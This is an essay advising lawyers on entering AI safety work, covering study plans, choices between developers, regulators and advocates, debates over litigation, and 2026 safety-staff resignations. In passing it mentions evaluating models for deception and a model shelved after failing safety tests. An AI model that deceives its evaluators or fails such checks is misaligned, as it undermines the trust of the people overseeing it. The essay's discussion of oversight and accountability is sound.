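The clause about testing "before deployment" supports the call to rethink, because a product lawyer's experience makes the wording look safe. But that lawyer can correct the mistake with some study and criticism from an engineer, without becoming a researcher. Hernandez's argument is strongest for lawyers at AI developers, at very large customers and at companies that give AI agents wide permissions. Even with the best possible training, a privacy lawyer at a hotel group would have little influence over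 catastrophic risk.

### Three moves, month by month

The timetable assumes that each person starts in January 2027 and keeps studying or working throughout. The student is American, while the other two could be in the United States or Europe.

| 2027 | Second-year law student | Privacy lawyer, eight years' practice | Commercial litigator or barrister |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Apply to LawAI by the 29th; start a course on the law of AI | Take a free introductory safety course | Check for conflicts of interest; read two system cards |
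| February | Redraft one clause of a frontier law | Review the permissions of one AI agent at work | Write questions for the author of an evaluation |
| March | Expect LawAI's decision by mid-month | Ask a safety researcher to criticise the review | Ask an evaluator to criticise the questions |
| April–May | Finish the course | Apply for a seminar or bootcamp | Help with an amicus brief for free |
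| June–August | Do the fellowship or a legal job; apply for clerkships | Lead the employer's work on AI agents | Publish an article on evidence from evaluations |
| September–December | Apply to government honours programmes; publish the summer's work | Apply for regulatory posts | Apply to public enforcers and advocacy groups |

#### The law student

A second-year student can research quickly and has time to learn, but has never advised a client or negotiated with an engineer. In the February exercise, the student rewrites a clause in two pages, and someone who tests models looks for ways around it. This is a low-effort way to test whether the work suits the student, since anyone who dislikes fixing the loopholes would probably dislike drafting rules.

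The fellowship pays $30,000 for ten weeks, including relocation money, compared with about $43,000 at a large firm that pays summer students at the rate of a $225,000 annual salary. A student who gives up a place at such a firm could also lose the chance of a permanent job there. LawAI also ran a remote-first *Winter Research Fellowship* of 8 to 12 weeks in early 2026, but a future one on similar dates would clash with classes.

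The most likely first job is a clerkship or a position in a firm's privacy or regulatory department, because few research institutes hire straight from law school. A former clerk can later lead policy work, as Arnold did, though Arnold also had a Harvard degree.

#### The privacy lawyer

Privacy lawyers already know how to find a company's AI systems, assess their risks and negotiate with vendors. They mainly need to learn about risks that don't involve personal data. They can review an AI agent's permissions to find out whether they enjoy such problems, then show the finished review to employers.

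The lawyer's first job would most likely be as AI governance counsel at their current employer or a similar company. A job at an AI developer is a realistic second step, because two more years of work would give the lawyer the experience that OpenAI and Anthropic ask for in their regulatory roles.

Hernandez did independent safety research while working in data protection and is now head of legal at EquiStamp, which runs safety evaluations. She explains on her profile page, *Katalina Hernandez*, that she reads technical papers, reproduces their main claims and connects them to legal duties. Dawn Maruna worked in IT and software training before law school, then in insurance law and technology contracts. She now oversees AI governance as a privacy lawyer at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company.

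#### The litigator or barrister

Litigators test evidence and can learn an unfamiliar technical subject before a trial. But they usually argue one side of a dispute about the past, while safety work often requires an honest estimate of what might happen. A good first test of readiness is to take one claim from a system card, such as "the model showed no sign of deception", and write ten questions for the person who tested it. If an evaluator finds most of the questions naive, the litigator needs more technical study before applying for jobs.

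A US litigator's first job in the field is most likely to be with a state attorney general or a firm that sues AI developers, provided there is no conflict of interest with a former client. Perryman went from litigation to a congressional committee, where he led its first investigation of facial recognition, and then to Uber. Most barristers are self-employed, so they can start by advising a safety organisation part-time while keeping their practice.

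In July 2026, Radzaj, the barrister who considers political will the bottleneck, described his move into AI safety after more than ten years in litigation and human rights. At first he struggled mainly with the amount of information and with working out which of it mattered. He was designing tests of how models handle criminal law, tracking what judges write about AI and considering whether evaluations should have standards of proof, as trials do. He was still asking readers for guidance, so his account covers the start of a move rather than a new job.

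## Should a safety-motivated lawyer work for developers, regulators or advocates?

A public enforcement office is probably the best employer in late 2026 for most lawyers who mainly want to reduce severe harm from AI, because these offices have strong legal powers but few people who can apply them to AI. That advice could easily change depending on how soon dangerous systems arrive and who else would take the job.

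### Developers

A developer's lawyers see test results and launch plans early enough to act on them. If dangerous systems are only a few years away, decisions at a handful of companies may matter more than any statute legislators could pass in time. Working at a developer can also give a lawyer credibility later, since legislators and journalists listen to people who know how the company works.

Some people known for their work on AI risk have joined AI developers. Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving a major funder of safety research after almost seven years to help design Claude's character. Cuéllar, the former California judge who helped lead the state's expert report on frontier AI, has also joined Anthropic.

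Developers sometimes hold back a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 after it failed the company's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Nothing public suggests that lawyers caused this, and there is little evidence of in-house counsel changing a safety decision.

The main objection to working for a developer is that it can easily replace a lawyer whose advice it dislikes, because its legal jobs pay very well. Safety staff may not be much more secure. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* reports that three senior ethics, safety and alignment staff left OpenAI within weeks, including Chloé Bakalar, reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, though it adds that nothing connects their decisions.

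OpenAI moved safety work closer to the people who build its models. Tom's Guide points out that this can reveal problems earlier but can also weaken a check on those people. Lawyers inside a product team face the same trade-off, because they hear of problems sooner but depend on the goodwill of colleagues they may have to stop. They also take on confidentiality duties that outlast the job.

### Regulators

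Competition between developers is the best reason to work for a regulator. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A regulator can remove some of that pressure by holding every company to the same rule, which no in-house lawyer can do.

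Benton (2026) calls for stricter incident reporting, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent compliance checks in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Government lawyers would have to write and enforce most of these rules. Michael Chen, who co-wrote Carnegie's advice on SB 53, now works at the California office that receives developers' incident reports. One good recruit makes more difference to an office with few specialists than to a developer's large legal department.

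But regulators can be slow, and a new president or attorney general can abandon years of work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety nonprofit, doubts that enough regulation will come in time. Italy's action against ChatGPT showed that delay is a bigger problem for fines than for urgent orders, so a lawyer who joins a regulator should prefer a team that can seek such orders.

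### Advocates

Advocates can do work that no company will pay for and no elected official has asked for. Nathan Calvin of Encode is a clear example. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reports that while legislators were negotiating SB 53, OpenAI urged the governor's office to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. Calvin alleges that OpenAI was trying to weaken the law. One more competent lawyer adds a great deal to a three-person group taking part in such a negotiation.

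Paid advocacy jobs are scarce, which is a problem for a graduate with student loans who needs a salary. Lawrence Lessig represented OpenAI whistleblowers for free while he was a professor at Harvard, and told Gazetteer SF that he was considering "every legal option" for 15 former employees. The results of advocacy are also hard to trace, as the campaign over OpenAI's restructuring showed.

### Does suing developers make them safer?

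People who work on AI safety disagree about lawsuits, the advocates' best-known tool. In an online exchange in 2026, sceptics argued that lawsuits push developers to focus on looking compliant and to think less about keeping their AI safe as it becomes more capable. They thought this was a particular danger in AI because safe development is hard to turn into a standard and courts have little experience with it. They also expected rich companies to absorb the losses, and feared that lawsuits would damage relations between the safety community and developers' staff.

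Their opponents replied that this reasoning would protect almost any large company from being sued, and that developers have no experience of building safe superhuman AI either. They put more weight on reputation than on damages. They thought public opinion can shift suddenly once enough people know how the companies behave, so lawsuits could add to the effect of campaigns and press coverage. They also thought if a justified lawsuit would end a developer's cooperation, that cooperation had never given outsiders much influence. Bereaved families have few other ways to get redress, and one participant said the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine had opened useful conversations with policymakers.

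The two sides came closest to agreeing on discovery. One sceptic had recently come to see lawyers as more useful, mostly because lawsuits uncover documents.

Better evidence could settle much of this dispute. To test whether lawsuits cause defensive compliance, researchers could hold the same dangerous conversations with chatbots from sued and unsued developers, before and after each case. The sceptics would be right if the sued companies added disclaimers but handled those conversations no better. To test whether lawsuits damage relationships, researchers could check whether developers cut off safety organisations that give claimants technical help. They could also compare public opinion polls taken before and after a trial, and count how often legislators cite documents from discovery.

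The limited evidence so far modestly favours suing. Musk's case against OpenAI failed but still produced Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models. Sceptics can point to the weaker promises in OpenAI's newer safety framework. However, OpenAI wrote that document to comply with regulation, so if the weaker promises are defensive, the objection applies to regulators as well as litigators. Redress is a separate reason to sue, because a family with a good claim needs a lawyer even if the lawsuit does nothing about catastrophic risk.

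### The resignations of 2026 and Bengio's call

Jacob Coxon researched model training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He urged researchers to consider calling for different conditions instead of just carrying on with their work.

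Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly confirmed parts of his account, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Their posts show that staff can sometimes criticise a developer in public without resigning.

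Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he responded to Coxon. He was about to join METR, the nonprofit evaluator, because he doubts the public will support restraint while nobody outside the companies can see what they are doing.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. According to Constantin, OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

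Bengio (2026) made the broadest appeal on 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He addressed researchers and said he was not judging those who stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough. He asked readers to join organisations such as LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. LawZero is his own nonprofit, so he has an interest in recruiting the people he wants to leave. The companies do not appear to have replied to him directly.

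A resignation can attract more attention than years of work inside a company. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, although developers' chief executives also called for a slowdown in the same days.

### What applies to lawyers

Bengio says he made the mistake of believing what he needed to believe so that he could keep doing work he loved. Lawyers can make the same mistake and may be even more prone to it, because their profession lets them argue for clients whose views they do not share, and they can easily stop asking whether the client ought to win.

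Coxon revealed fears that colleagues had expressed to him privately, and Hubinger revealed that Anthropic lacked a plan. A lawyer who learned either of these things while advising the company, and resigned over it, would normally have to keep the reason for resigning secret.

Robinson's career suggests a way to avoid this problem. The Org's *David Robinson* apparently describes the same man, a member of OpenAI's safety team who had been an adjunct professor at Georgetown's law school. He worked on transparency rather than legal advice, so a lawyer's duty to a client would not normally have covered what he learned. Lawyers who want to remain free to speak can look for similar jobs in policy or research, provided they do not also give the company legal advice. They would still have to obey their contracts and trade secret law.

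A lawyer's departure also affects a developer less than a researcher's does. Bengio appeals to researchers because his nonprofit needs their scarce skills. If a developer's lawyers all left at once, some contracts and filings would be late, but its engineers could continue training models.

A lawyer also cannot take a job at a developer in order to obstruct it. Secretly delaying a lawful launch that managers had chosen would betray the client. In the United States, personal opposition that seriously limits the help a lawyer can give is itself a conflict of interest. The same duty to the client limits lawyers who work for regulators or advocates, since an attorney general can drop a case that a staff lawyer believes in, and a bereaved parent can settle one.

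### Does any legal work matter?

Some people in the safety field doubt that legal work of any kind does much to reduce catastrophic risk. The most dangerous decisions are often lawful, fines are small and courts usually act after the harm. Compliance work is also only indirectly aimed at safety. A lawyer who accepts these arguments might do more good by campaigning, or by donating part of a large-firm salary to safety research.

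They are right about most legal jobs, including most AI jobs. But some jobs would help turn political support into enforceable limits. Benton writes that a slowdown lacks both political will and legal cover, because companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could face antitrust liability. Competition lawyers could work on the antitrust problem now. The US Justice Department has a procedure for telling companies in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Its answer would not prevent private lawsuits, such as the one AI users have already brought, so lawyers would also need to draft an exemption for Congress to pass.

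Lawyers from other dangerous industries could also help. Robinson wrote that AI companies do not know how to match the care taken at a nuclear plant, "but other people do", and those people include lawyers who have worked on reactor licences. Poor legal work can cause problems, as the gap in SB 53 over hacking incidents showed.

### Timing, replaceability, later jobs and fit

Even people who worry about AI have very different expectations about timing. Benton thinks AI agents smarter than any human may exist within a couple of years, while Hubinger's estimate covers a decade. A lawyer who expects danger within two years should choose work they can already do well, while one who expects it in ten has time to train for several years first.

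The effect of taking a job is the difference between what the lawyer would achieve and what the person hired instead would achieve. Safety staff at developers often say that less conscientious people would replace them if they left, which is a good reason to stay only if it is true. If the developer would hire someone equally careful and persuasive, whether a particular lawyer joins or leaves makes little difference to safety.

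The order of jobs matters because some of them close off later ones. The table shows the usual position in the United States.

| First job | Later work for a developer | Later work for a regulator | Later work for claimants or advocates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Open, with limits on acting against the first employer | Open, except for matters handled for the developer | No related cases against that developer without its consent; colleagues may be barred too |
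| Regulator | Open, except for cases handled in government | Open | Open, with the same exception |
| Advocate | Few formal limits, but a developer may not want a former opponent | Mostly open | Open, subject to duties to former clients |

A lawyer who is unsure should start with a regulator. Starting at a developer is the riskiest choice for anyone who may later want to sue one.

Personal fit can outweigh all of this, because people who dislike their work tend to do it badly and leave. A lawyer who hates public conflict may not last at a nonprofit that receives subpoenas, and one who needs to speak freely would find it hard to work in a developer's legal department.

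A new American graduate with good grades and no experience cannot yet get a legal job at an AI developer, so she is choosing between a state attorney general's office and a small advocacy group. If she expects dangerous systems in about ten years, she should choose the attorney general's office. She would learn to run investigations there and could later move to a developer or an advocacy group. If she expects them in two years, she should choose the advocacy group. A three-person nonprofit could have her drafting amendments within weeks, whereas at the attorney general's office she would still be learning procedure when they arrived.

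A senior trade lawyer who has spent 15 years on export licences faces a different choice. He has offers from the Commerce Department and from a developer that also rents out chips. In either job he would stop illegal diversions of chips. The figures below are invented.

| Diversions stopped each year | Commerce Department | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By him | 10 | 6 |
| By the person hired instead | 0 if the post stays empty; 9 if a strong rival takes it | 3 |
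| Difference he makes | 10 or 1 | 3 |

The lawyer should take the government post if it would otherwise stay empty. If another strong candidate would fill it, he does more good at the developer, even though he would stop fewer diversions there. Before deciding, he can ask how long the post has been vacant and how many people have applied.

Both offers make sense only if keeping chips out of the wrong hands abroad reduces the danger. Neither job does much about the risk from American developers. If he thinks that risk is greater, he would do better to help an advocacy group work out how inspectors could verify a slowdown, since he already knows how to check who has advanced chips and what they use them for.
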